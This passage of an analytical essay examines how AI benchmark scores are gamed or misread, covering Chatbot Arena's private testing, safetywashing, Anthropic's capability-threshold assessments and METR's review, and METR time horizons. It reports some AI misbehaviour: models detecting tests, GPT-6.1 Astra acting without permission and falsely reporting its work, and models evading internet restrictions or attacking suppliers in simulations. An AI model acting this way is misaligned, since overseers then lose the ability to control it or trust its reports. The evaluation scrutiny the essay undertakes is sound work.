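Some models also got far more exposure than others. The most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34 per cent of a day's contests, while the highest figure for the small company Reka was 3.3 per cent. Arena had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, although it listed only 47 as retired. These removals affected about 88 per cent of models with freely downloadable parameters, compared with 80 per cent of proprietary ones. In a simulation with four invented models, Singh and colleagues showed that removing one while voters' questions were changing could reorder the rest, but the simulation doesn't measure how often this happened in practice.

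Each contest also shows providers what voters ask. Companies that run a model on their own servers see all the prompts sent to it, while others may get only a sample. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of all Arena's test prompts and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7 per cent. The prompts are useful because some recur, with about 7 per cent of those from December 2024 appearing again word for word in January.

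To see how much the data could help, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model with different shares of Arena data. They tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with another AI model as judge. The copy trained with no Arena data beat a rival from Meta 23.5 per cent of the time. The copy with 30 per cent Arena data won 42.7 per cent of the time, and the copy with 70 per cent won 49.9 per cent. Their scores on the general-knowledge exam MMLU were 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 per cent respectively. Training on Arena data therefore helped with Arena-style questions but slightly lowered general-knowledge scores.

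### The best of 27

Among ten equally good variants, the top score will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average, purely by chance. If Meta's 27 variants had all been equally good, the highest rating would have been about two standard errors too high.

The standard error depends on the number of votes. The table assumes that each variant faces evenly matched opponents with known ratings and that nobody declares a tie.

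| Votes per variant | Standard error (points) | Expected excess for the best of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 | 22 |
| 3,000 | 6 | 13 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 7 |

An extra 22 points raises a model's expected share of wins against an equal opponent only from 50 to about 53 per cent, but it can move the model up several places near the top of a crowded leaderboard. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena that they were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

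LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the 17-point gap between the identical copies was ordinary noise because their margins of error overlapped. That is correct, since the margins were about 21 points either way. But noise alone lets a company gain by publishing the better of two scores, so the objection doesn't answer the complaint about selection.

Arena had a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues used simulations to estimate how much private testing could add to a score. Their paper reports about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. More variants should give a bigger boost, so the two figures must assume very different spreads among the variants. Arena objected that the simulated spread was arbitrary and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes,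 which is close to the 14 points from the simple calculation.

Arena also pointed out that the effect fades as new votes arrive. If a company picks the best of 27 variants after 1,000 votes each, and the winner then collects 2,000 more, the expected excess falls from 22 points to about 7. The excess would disappear at once if Arena discarded the old votes.

Fresh votes remove only the luck from a variant's score. Real variants differ in length, tone and formatting, and a company that tests 27 of them can find the one that Arena's voters like best. Arena considers this a benefit because it "helps providers identify their best models". Whether it is depends on whether the goal is to please voters or their preferences are a proxy for something else. If a customer wants accurate legal research, a variant that wins votes with its cheerful tone may be no better, and its rating will stay high however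 many people vote.

### Arena's other replies and what it changed

On favouritism, Arena replied that any provider could test as many variants as Arena's system had room for, and that large companies submitted more because they built more. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. It also denied having an unstated policy, saying it had published its rules on unreleased models on March 1, 2024. But it promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that providers may test several variants. This suggests that the earlier rules had not made this option clear, and a small laboratory could easily have missed it.

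Part of the dispute over data was about definitions. Arena rejected the claim that open-source models made up only 8.8 per cent of the leaderboard, and said the true share was 40.9 per cent once open-weight models such as Llama were included. Singh and colleagues count open-source and open-weight models separately, and their two figures add up to 38.6 per cent, which is close to Arena's total. Arena did not deny showing some models more than others, and said it showed the best ones more often to give users a better experience.

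Arena also rejected the claim that its data could improve performance by 112 per cent, the relative gain from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent in the training experiment. It objected that the gain was measured on ArenaHard, which uses a fixed set of questions and no human voters. Singh and colleagues had relied on ArenaHard's 98.6 per cent correlation with Arena's rankings, but a correlation across existing models may not hold for models trained for the test, which is the sort of failure they warn about. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data help on Arena-like questions, but it doesn't show how many places a company would gain in Arena's rankings.

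Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private score, limit each provider to perhaps three private variants at a time, retire open and proprietary models at equal rates, show models more fairly and list all retired models. Arena agreed to list retired models, and LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* promises a public list from June 15, 2025. Arena also introduced a warning label. It first planned to call a score provisional only if the provider had tested more than ten models in parallel. The broader policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* labels any privately tested model's score preliminary until "enough" fresh votes arrive, but doesn't specify how many.

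The same policy still lets providers test several variants and withdraw them, and sets no public limit. According to the policy, Arena normally shows public models equally often, with exceptions, and reweights the votes so that unequal exposure doesn't bias the ratings. But reweighting doesn't give less exposed providers the prompts they missed. Arena addressed the Llama 4 problem more directly. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a provider that wants a model's score listed before its official release must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model, and Arena removes the model if it differs.

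### Investors back the scorekeeper

Investors backed LMArena despite the controversy. CNA's *AI startup LMArena triples its valuation to $1.7 billion in latest fundraise* reports that the company raised $100 million in May 2025, the month after *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared. In January 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (HedgeCo.Net, 2026) puts its valuation that October at $3.1 billion.

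Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. The service started in September 2025, and LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the laboratories it works with. Annualised revenue had passed $30 million by December 2025, and UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, citing TechCrunch, reports that it reached $100 million in June 2026. The sales are better evidence that AI companies care what Arena's voters think than any journalist's remark. They don't show that a higher rank brings a laboratory more investment, because a company might buy the data only to improve its product.

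The arrangement gives Arena a reason to please its biggest customers. Arena also has a reason not to be caught doing so, since its evaluations would be worth much less if people stopped trusting the ranking.

### One model, two headline scores

A company can also change a headline number without changing the model or the questions. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. When the test came out in March 2026, the best of the leading AI models scored about half a per cent. On September 3, 2026, as OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the foundation published two scores for it, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

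The two scores differ because they came from different harnesses, the software that presents the task to a model and passes on its actions. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every provider. The higher score came from a second harness with context-management features designed by OpenAI, which control what a model keeps in its limited working memory during a long task. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). A headline in The Next Web that month read "OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model". ARC Prize treats 62.7 per cent as the like-for-like figure.

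The headline overstates the case a little. Astra's 62.7 per cent on the standard harness was already far better than the March result, and nobody has shown that a weaker model would reach 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's features. The right score to use depends on the decision. An investor comparing Astra with its rivals needs the standard figure, unless the rivals are also tested with their own memory tools. A customer who would use Astra with OpenAI's software may reasonably care more about the higher one. It is misleading, though, to quote 99.9 per cent beside a rival's score from the standard harness.

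Scoring rules can matter as much as harnesses. Arena has a separate leaderboard for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. One of the leaderboard's scores measures how well agents respond to correction. Until September 2026, that score counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* explains that a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, while one that got things right the first time earned no credit. Arena changed the formula to count both fixing mistakes and getting things right the first time.

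### Prestige in safety research

Safety researchers need publications and funding too, and a better score on a safety benchmark can help with both. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) asked whether such scores reflected work on safety. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to reduce many language models' results on ordinary tests of ability to one capability score per model, then checked how closely each safety benchmark followed that score.

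Scores on many safety benchmarks, including well-known tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge, closely tracked models' general capability. A company could therefore appear to make its models safer on those tests just by making them more capable. Ren and colleagues called presenting such gains as safety progress "safetywashing". Some benchmarks showed little relation to capability, and on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous. Ren and colleagues wanted researchers to report these correlations and concentrate on safety problems that greater capability would not solve.

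A benchmark can still be useful when the correlation is close. A medical chatbot that knows more may give less dangerous advice, and its patients benefit whatever the reason. The study's argument is about credit and effort, because money meant for safety does little good if it pays for improvements that commercial competition would have produced anyway. To learn whether a particular safety technique works, researchers would have to compare the same model with and without it, since a correlation across different models can't show this. Low correlation is also a poor goal in itself, because a benchmark that produced random numbers would achieve it too.

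A later review, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), examined 210 safety benchmarks and found other weaknesses. Of these benchmarks, 81 per cent tested only for known kinds of failure with prepared prompts, and just 34 per cent stated which risks they left out. For 79 per cent, the main or only result was a pass rate or equivalent, which counts a rude reply and instructions for violence as the same kind of failure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between levels of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels they used.

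Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, one model they examined, refused about 98 per cent of requests concerning self-harm and 85 per cent of requests for sexual content. Although these rates look fairly similar, by the formula the model would let through a self-harm request about once in 100,000 queries and a request for sexual content about 820 times as often. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content and a higher one for violence than its formula gives.) The calculation leaves out severity, and one bad answer about self-harm could matter more than hundreds of explicit stories.

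Lotfi and colleagues doubt that methods that worked for measuring ability will also work for safety. There is usually a correct answer to whether a program runs or a translation is accurate, but people have to agree on what counts as safe before anyone can score it. They point out that nobody has yet shown that better scores on safety benchmarks correspond to real progress in safety, as better scores on ability tests did to real progress in ability.

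Competition on these scores is still growing. In October 2026 Arena launched an Alignment Index, which ranks models by how often they take unauthorised actions, attribute claims to the wrong source or falsely report that they have finished a task. It uses records of real work by agents, so it may catch failures that prepared prompts would miss. UA.News reported that several OpenAI models led the preliminary table, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in sixth place. Laboratories can now advertise their rank for alignment as they do for coding, and the company that runs the table also sells them evaluations.

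## What happens when safety sign-off rests on a score?

A laboratory gains by scoring low on many safety tests, rather than high as on a leaderboard, because under its own policy a low score counts as evidence that the model can't do something dangerous.

### How a rule-out test works

In what developers call a rule-out test, the developer chooses tasks that any model with a dangerous ability should be able to do, and sets a passing level beforehand. If the model falls short, the developer concludes that it lacks the ability and goes ahead without the safeguards the ability would require. For example, anyone who could replace a junior AI researcher must be able to make slow code run faster, so a model that can't do this isn't yet a replacement.

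Passing a rule-out test doesn't show that a model has reached the threshold, because a model that speeds up the code may still be very bad at planning a month's work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes how the company tested the model, calls rule-out tests "early proxies of each threshold". Passing one means only that the company has to look for other evidence.

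When a model fails a test of dangerous capabilities, the result is reassuring only if the developer tried hard to get the model to pass. Researchers call this effort elicitation, and it includes writing better prompts, giving the model more time and tools, and improving the software around it, known as a harness or scaffold.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and knows that harmless models fail the test for it 90 per cent of the time. If elicitation is thorough and dangerous models fail only 2 per cent of the time, a failed test lowers the chance of danger to about 0.6 per cent. If elicitation is careless and dangerous models fail 30 per cent of the time, a failed test lowers it only to about 8 per cent. An outsider who doesn't know how the developer ran the test can't tell the two failures apart.

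Models can also sometimes distinguish a test from real use, so a score may describe only their behavior when they detect a likely test. Anthropic acknowledges that this ability makes its newest models harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

### One score, opposite incentives

Coding ability attracts customers, but it is also part of what would let a model take over AI research. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic notes that some of the coding tests it reports as achievements also inform the safety tests required by its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems in which OpenAI's auditors later found serious faults, is used for both purposes. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic compares the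 model's score on it with rival models' scores and lists a harder subset of the problems among the tests of dangerous autonomy.

When a score helps to sell a model, the developer has a reason to look for a better one. Opus 4.6 scored 80.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, and Anthropic then raised this to 81.4 per cent with instructions that included using tools more than 100 times. On a safety test for dangerous capabilities, the same work can only raise the score and make the launch harder. The developer can therefore get a low score without cheating, by stopping its search for improvements sooner.

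The choice of scaffold can decide whether a model passes a test. One of Anthropic's autonomy tests asks a model to speed up the low-level code that runs on AI chips. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental scaffold, well above the 300-fold level that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of an expert's work. Anthropic reports that the model achieved less than half that speed-up with the standard scaffold, which would have left it below 300-fold.

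Anthropic disclosed the higher result. It also generally tests several versions of a model from different points in training, some of them without safety training, and counts the highest score any version achieves, which works against the temptation to stop testing early. Publishing the best of many results made companies look better on Chatbot Arena, but here it is the cautious choice because a higher score means the model may be more dangerous. Outsiders still have to trust the company about how much effort went into each test.

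Developers mostly use separate and often private tests for dangerous abilities, so they can work hard on the tests customers see and less hard on the safety tests. If customers and safety staff relied on the same score, the two incentives would partly cancel out. A developer that held the score down to avoid safeguards would lose sales, and one that inflated it would take on unnecessary safety duties. The temptation to score low on safety tests also depends on how burdensome the extra duties would be, and in the best-documented case they were fairly light.

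### Sixteen members of staff

Anthropic's policy had a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model crossed if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. In November 2025, Opus 4.5 "just barely" reached the preset levels on the tests meant to rule this out, so Anthropic also relied on staff impressions and a survey of 18 heavy users, none of whom thought the model could do the job. Opus 4.6, assessed in February 2026, exceeded most of those levels, and Anthropic based its judgment primarily on impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 employees.

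The model passed most of the benchmarks and the outcome stayed the same, so in practice the benchmarks didn't decide it. By the logic of a rule-out test, Anthropic was entitled to look at further evidence. But such a test constrains a developer only if that evidence could lead to a different answer. Nobody has shown that the benchmarks had drifted, and the simplest explanation is that the models had become too capable for them.

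The survey's central question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. Eleven of the 16 respondents thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely", with some reason, because several had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this one. It concluded that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

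Anthropic argued that the threshold was very high and that success on short tasks did not show that a model had met it. A real researcher needs to solve problems with colleagues and stay on course for weeks, and the company believed Opus 4.6 would fail at this even with a researcher's information and access. But it also reported that some respondents thought the model would already qualify with a powerful enough scaffold, and said it was plausible that models with very good scaffolds were close to the threshold.

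Anthropic also argued that the exact answer mattered less because crossing AI R&D-4 would have required a level of security already in place and a written case explaining how the company had reduced the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own. After Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write such a case for every more capable frontier model, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It published the one for Opus 4.6 on February 10. A mistaken survey result would therefore have changed few of the safeguards. This is a sensible way to deal with a weak measurement, as long as the safeguards are not too burdensome to adopt without proof that they are needed.

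Other risks were harder to handle this way. For help with weapons of mass destruction, Anthropic relied partly on a trial with biology experts. The experts did slightly worse with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, and their plans still contained errors that would have caused the plans to fail. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the next threshold, but said this was less clear than it would like. On cyber attacks, Opus 4.6 saturated all the company's current tests, scoring about 100 per cent on the well-known Cybench. The policy had no formal cyber threshold, so it required no action in response to these scores.

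Anthropic also made the judgment internally. One team wrote the assessment, another criticised it, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy made the decision. Anthropic also disclosed that its engineers, who were short of time, had used Opus 4.6 itself to debug the software that tested it. They found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals that might have led it to interfere, but people who accept code they don't fully understand may miss such evidence.

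### METR's review

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined the same survey a few months later while reviewing part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. In that report, Anthropic used the survey to argue that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to establish this.

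One serious objection was that the lowest answer staff could choose, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", covered too wide a range. An employee who put the chance at 1 per cent and one who put it at 45 per cent would have ticked the same box. If all 16 had put it at 40 per cent, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* recommends adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people enter any percentage.

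METR also doubted that staff could judge this well. Its randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it sceptical of what people report about AI's effect on their own work. It was especially sceptical of guesses about the most a model could do with better tools when they came from people who had not used the model for long. The survey gives some reason for doubt too, since respondents put their own productivity gains anywhere from 30 to 700 per cent, although some of that range may reflect real differences between their jobs.

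METR raised two further objections that would have applied even to a perfect survey. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other sciences because it assumed models would automate AI research first. METR thought this likely but wanted an explicit argument, preferably with evidence from other fields. It also pointed out that AI could be dangerous without replacing researchers entirely. If models wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction, progress could still accelerate enormously.

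METR rated several other problems as minor. The survey had only 16 responses. Anthropic told staff in the title and introduction that it would use the survey to decide whether the threshold applied, and a heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic also followed up only the more alarming answers. If two of the five people who gave those answers and two of the other eleven had misread the question, the follow-up would have corrected only the first two. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but found no reason in them to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone.

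One of the five never directly said the chance was below 50 per cent. Anthropic thought this person was "clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer. METR called this a significant issue in its original review. It published a second version of the review that assumed Anthropic would correct the error, and still found the evidence inadequate.

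METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere. It had run its own tests on Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had largely automated a dangerous field of science. Private information from Anthropic, including examples of the model's mistakes, also helped but wasn't enough on its own. Without the outside evidence, METR would have asked for much more information and might have rated some of its objections as critical.

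That evidence makes it likely that Anthropic's judgment was right, but much of it came from months of public use, so it wasn't available when the company decided to release the model. The lack of public reports is also weak evidence about research inside an AI company, where Anthropic expected this danger to appear first.

METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement that let Anthropic check the review for sensitive information, and because the process was still a pilot, Anthropic could also veto publication. It did not block the review or remove anything from it. That counts in Anthropic's favour, since the review was unflattering, but a reviewer who hopes for access next time may still soften a criticism. METR was free to tell people throughout that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if it had never appeared. METR wants future companies to be able to redact reviews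 but not block them, which would also matter to anyone proposing independent auditors.

### From replacing a researcher to doubling the pace

Anthropic released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in the same month as Opus 4.6. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces a list of complaints by the AI-policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including that version 3 abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it can't provide enough assurance about the risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, such as delaying a model called Mythos.

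If a company drops such a commitment, a worrying result is less likely to stop anything. But the company also has less to lose from finding one, so it has less reason to avoid looking. By the reasoning of Frankel and Kartik's model, lowering the stakes should make a score more accurate. The company might therefore learn more about its AI models from tests that bind it less, although outsiders would have to trust it more to act on the results.

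Anthropic also changed what it measures. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to the policy. In September, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 stated that internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development", which would mean AI was letting the company make two years' progress in one.

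This test addresses METR's point about partial automation, because it would detect a large acceleration even if people still chose the direction. It is also closer to the danger than a coding benchmark is. But "attributable" makes the test hard to apply, because nobody can observe how fast a company would have progressed without AI. By contrast, a developer can calculate the computing power used to train a model, which some laws use to set thresholds.

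Suppose a laboratory's models used to improve by 10 points a year on an index of ability and now improve by 30. Over the same period, the laboratory has also hired more people and bought more computers. If those alone would have raised the pace to 16 points a year, AI has multiplied that pace by about 1.9, and the laboratory is below the threshold. If they would have raised it only to 14, the multiple is about 2.1, and the laboratory is above the threshold. It can end up on either side without anyone making an obviously unreasonable assumption.

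Anthropic had meanwhile found other ways to support its judgments. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, concluded that the model did not go beyond the company's most capable one. Relying on this comparison is reasonable if the earlier assessment was sound, but the weaknesses of that assessment then carry over to each new judgment. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 placed the model well below the company's human researchers and found that its effect on the pace of research was in line with current trends. METR's testing was consistent with this.

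The Mythos 5.1 card also raised the company's estimate of the risk that a model with harmful goals would cause a catastrophe, from "very low" to "low". Uncertainty had increased after the disclosure of incidents in which models misbehaved during cyber evaluations. The estimate therefore rose because of how models had behaved rather than because one had crossed a preset score.

### 1.88 against a threshold of 2

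Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it told customers that the model had helped engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations" and had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. In the accompanying system card, the company said it believed that using the model internally did not double the pace of its AI research. These claims could both be true, since research involves much more than hard, well-defined problems, but they show how differently a company can describe the same model to customers and in a safety assessment.

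In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz objects strongly to the second claim. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate was for a more advanced internal model, but Mowshowitz considers the two models reasonably close in ability. He also cites an estimate of 1.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. The result was 2 or more in 32 of 100 repetitions of the statistical analysis.

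Whether such an estimate counts as crossing the threshold depends on who has to prove what. An estimate of 1.88 is not enough to show that the acceleration has reached 2, but Anthropic can't rule out an acceleration of 2 either, because the interval includes much higher values. A safety threshold should normally put the burden of proof on the developer, as a rule-out test is meant to do, so Mowshowitz has the better argument. The repetitions suggest something like a one-in-three chance that the true figure was at least 2, though they aren't exactly probabilities.

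The day after the release, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledged in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold after all. For the policy to apply, the company must "observe or expect" the specified acceleration. Anthropic said it had based its determination on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. This makes the two statements formally consistent. Anthropic therefore relied on a forecast while the measured score was still arguable, which is probably safer than waiting for a clear measurement that might arrive too late.

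Mowshowitz considers it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened Mythos 5.2 to stay below the threshold of 2. His evidence is that METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the one released. The versions could differ for many innocent reasons, and he offers no direct evidence of intent. If a company did weaken a model, the public version would at least be less capable, not just score lower. But the threshold concerns research inside the company, which might keep using the stronger version.

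Mowshowitz quotes METR's assessment that Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate Anthropic's AI research, though METR was uncertain. METR reported that the model solved a clear majority of an internal set of research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work. Anthropic used to ask staff whether a model could replace a junior researcher, which required them to imagine what it could do. Tasks of this length provide more direct evidence, but Anthropic's best models are already close to saturating at least one of its long tests.

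### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which guides its safety decisions, uses two capability thresholds, High and Critical. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explains that a model at the Critical level for cyber security may be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber security in February 2026. By September it had designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical.

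OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra in August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a leading laboratory slowing down a model specifically because of cyber concerns. OpenAI also introduced new safety and security requirements and paused a large training run, which it restarted on August 28. Six days later it began releasing Astra, but limited the model's most powerful cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

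So a model that reached the higher danger level still went on sale. This is consistent with the threshold if its purpose is to require stronger safeguards, but the safety of the release then depends on how well those safeguards work. To measure this, OpenAI tested Astra against methods that had broken through earlier safeguards and ran new automated attacks on it, according to its safety overview for the model. Resistance to these attacks is useful evidence, but it can't show that nobody will invent a better one. OpenAI now has the difficulty of ruling out failures in the safeguards instead of dangerous abilities in the model.

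Testers can also disagree about how a model behaves. OpenAI found Astra better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a simulation to test whether models would carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers. Astra was more likely to do so than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both results may be correct, because a model can improve on average and still get worse in one dangerous situation, which a sign-off based on the average would miss.

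### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but said on September 28 that it had shelved the release because of its own safety tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and reporting accurately on its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests the model carried on without asking for permission or gave a false account of what it had done.

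These tests concerned the model's conduct, unlike a test meant to rule out a dangerous ability. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the article does not name. Comparing a model with its predecessor is a practical way to notice a problem, but it doesn't show that the predecessor was safe enough.

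The case also shows why a developer can't always improve every score at once. According to Mint, GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult. Customers want a model that persists, but such a model may also keep going when it should stop and ask, so OpenAI had to choose between more persistence and a lower risk of unauthorised actions. If OpenAI had based its launch decision only on how many tasks the model finished, it would have rewarded the behaviour that worried the safety team.

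This is good evidence that internal tests can block a commercially valuable release. OpenAI had meant to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, and made the announcement a day before its annual developer conference. The case is weaker evidence that the decision rested on a score. Jain referred to a bar, but the press reports don't give the scores or the level required. OpenAI was also already under heavy scrutiny. A few days earlier it had halted much of its work on its most capable models after another model, in training, got around restrictions on its internet access. Mint notes that this other model was not GPT-6.1 Astra, but the incident may have made OpenAI's leaders more cautious in general.

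Developers can also slow down without a bad score. In November 2026 Anthropic planned to begin pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, for its next generation of models. Amodei postponed this until January 2027 to improve security and alignment standards, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. He said the delay was a precaution, not a response to any incident or well-founded concern, and that the company might extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

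## Is the METR time horizon being asked to decide too much?

METR, the non-profit that found fault with Anthropic's staff survey, is better known for a chart that plots AI models by release date and "time horizon". A model's time horizon is roughly the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Most people find this measure easier to understand than a percentage on a coding exam because they can picture an hour's work.

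### From human hours to one number

METR starts by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security to attempt each task as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives less weight to unusually slow attempts. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks. Every task is self-contained, and software can score the result.

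A model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which is an S-shaped curve that starts near 100 per cent for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones. If a task takes a person time t, the predicted chance of success is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50 per cent horizon. β sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the 80 per cent horizon as h × (1/4)^(1/β).

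GPT-5, for example, had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These figures imply a β of about 0.8, so the curve predicts success on about 66 per cent of attempts at one-hour tasks and 26 per cent at eight-hour tasks.

The 80 per cent horizon is more useful to somebody who wants to hand work over without checking all of it. But it comes from the same curve, so it isn't an independent measurement. One of the original paper's main authors explains in a note for METR that a model's 80 per cent horizon can fall when the model improves on long tasks, because the improvement flattens the whole curve. The author adds that METR publishes no 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths, almost none of them faulty. For GPT-5 the formula would give about half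 a minute, but the curve isn't reliable that far out.

The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people. Models usually finish a task several times faster, so the horizon isn't the length of time a model can work alone. It also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance of success on every task of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third and failed on every attempt at another third.

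### Who uses it, and for what

Much of the attention to the METR time horizon consists only of people citing it. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) says the tech world seems, some days, to hang on the latest update to one graph. The *New York Times* has written about the graph at length, and *The Atlantic* used it as evidence in an article on whether AI is a financial bubble.

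In January 2026 Pat Grady and Sonya Huang, partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia, named the performance of long-horizon agents as the one exponential curve to bet on. They used METR's seven-month doubling to predict that by 2028 agents would work "reliably" on tasks that take an expert a day, by 2034 on tasks that take a year, and by 2037 on tasks that take a century. At that rate, the best published 50 per cent horizon, then nearly five hours, would have reached an eight-hour day within about five months. The later date of 2028 suggests that they were allowing for a higher success rate, though "reliably" is a strong word for any version of this measure.

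Sequoia's article uses the time horizon to argue for investing, but it doesn't show that Sequoia funded any company because of it. One critic suspects that the graph has influenced large investments but admits to never having been in a boardroom. Sequoia also relied on the trend across the industry. An investor who uses that trend to decide how much to put into AI gives each laboratory little reason to raise its own score, unlike one who backs whichever laboratory ranks highest.

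Forecasters depend on the time horizon more directly, because they put it into their models. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. According to the note for METR, the project's forecast depends heavily on how quickly growth in the horizon speeds up, and there is little data on this. Changing that assumption alone can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

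A single result can also mislead forecasters. After GPT-5's release in August 2025, one reader took its 25-minute figure as strong evidence against the *AI 2027* curve, which showed four hours by the end of that year. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours at an 80 per cent success rate in early 2026, so on this measure the curve was only a few months early.

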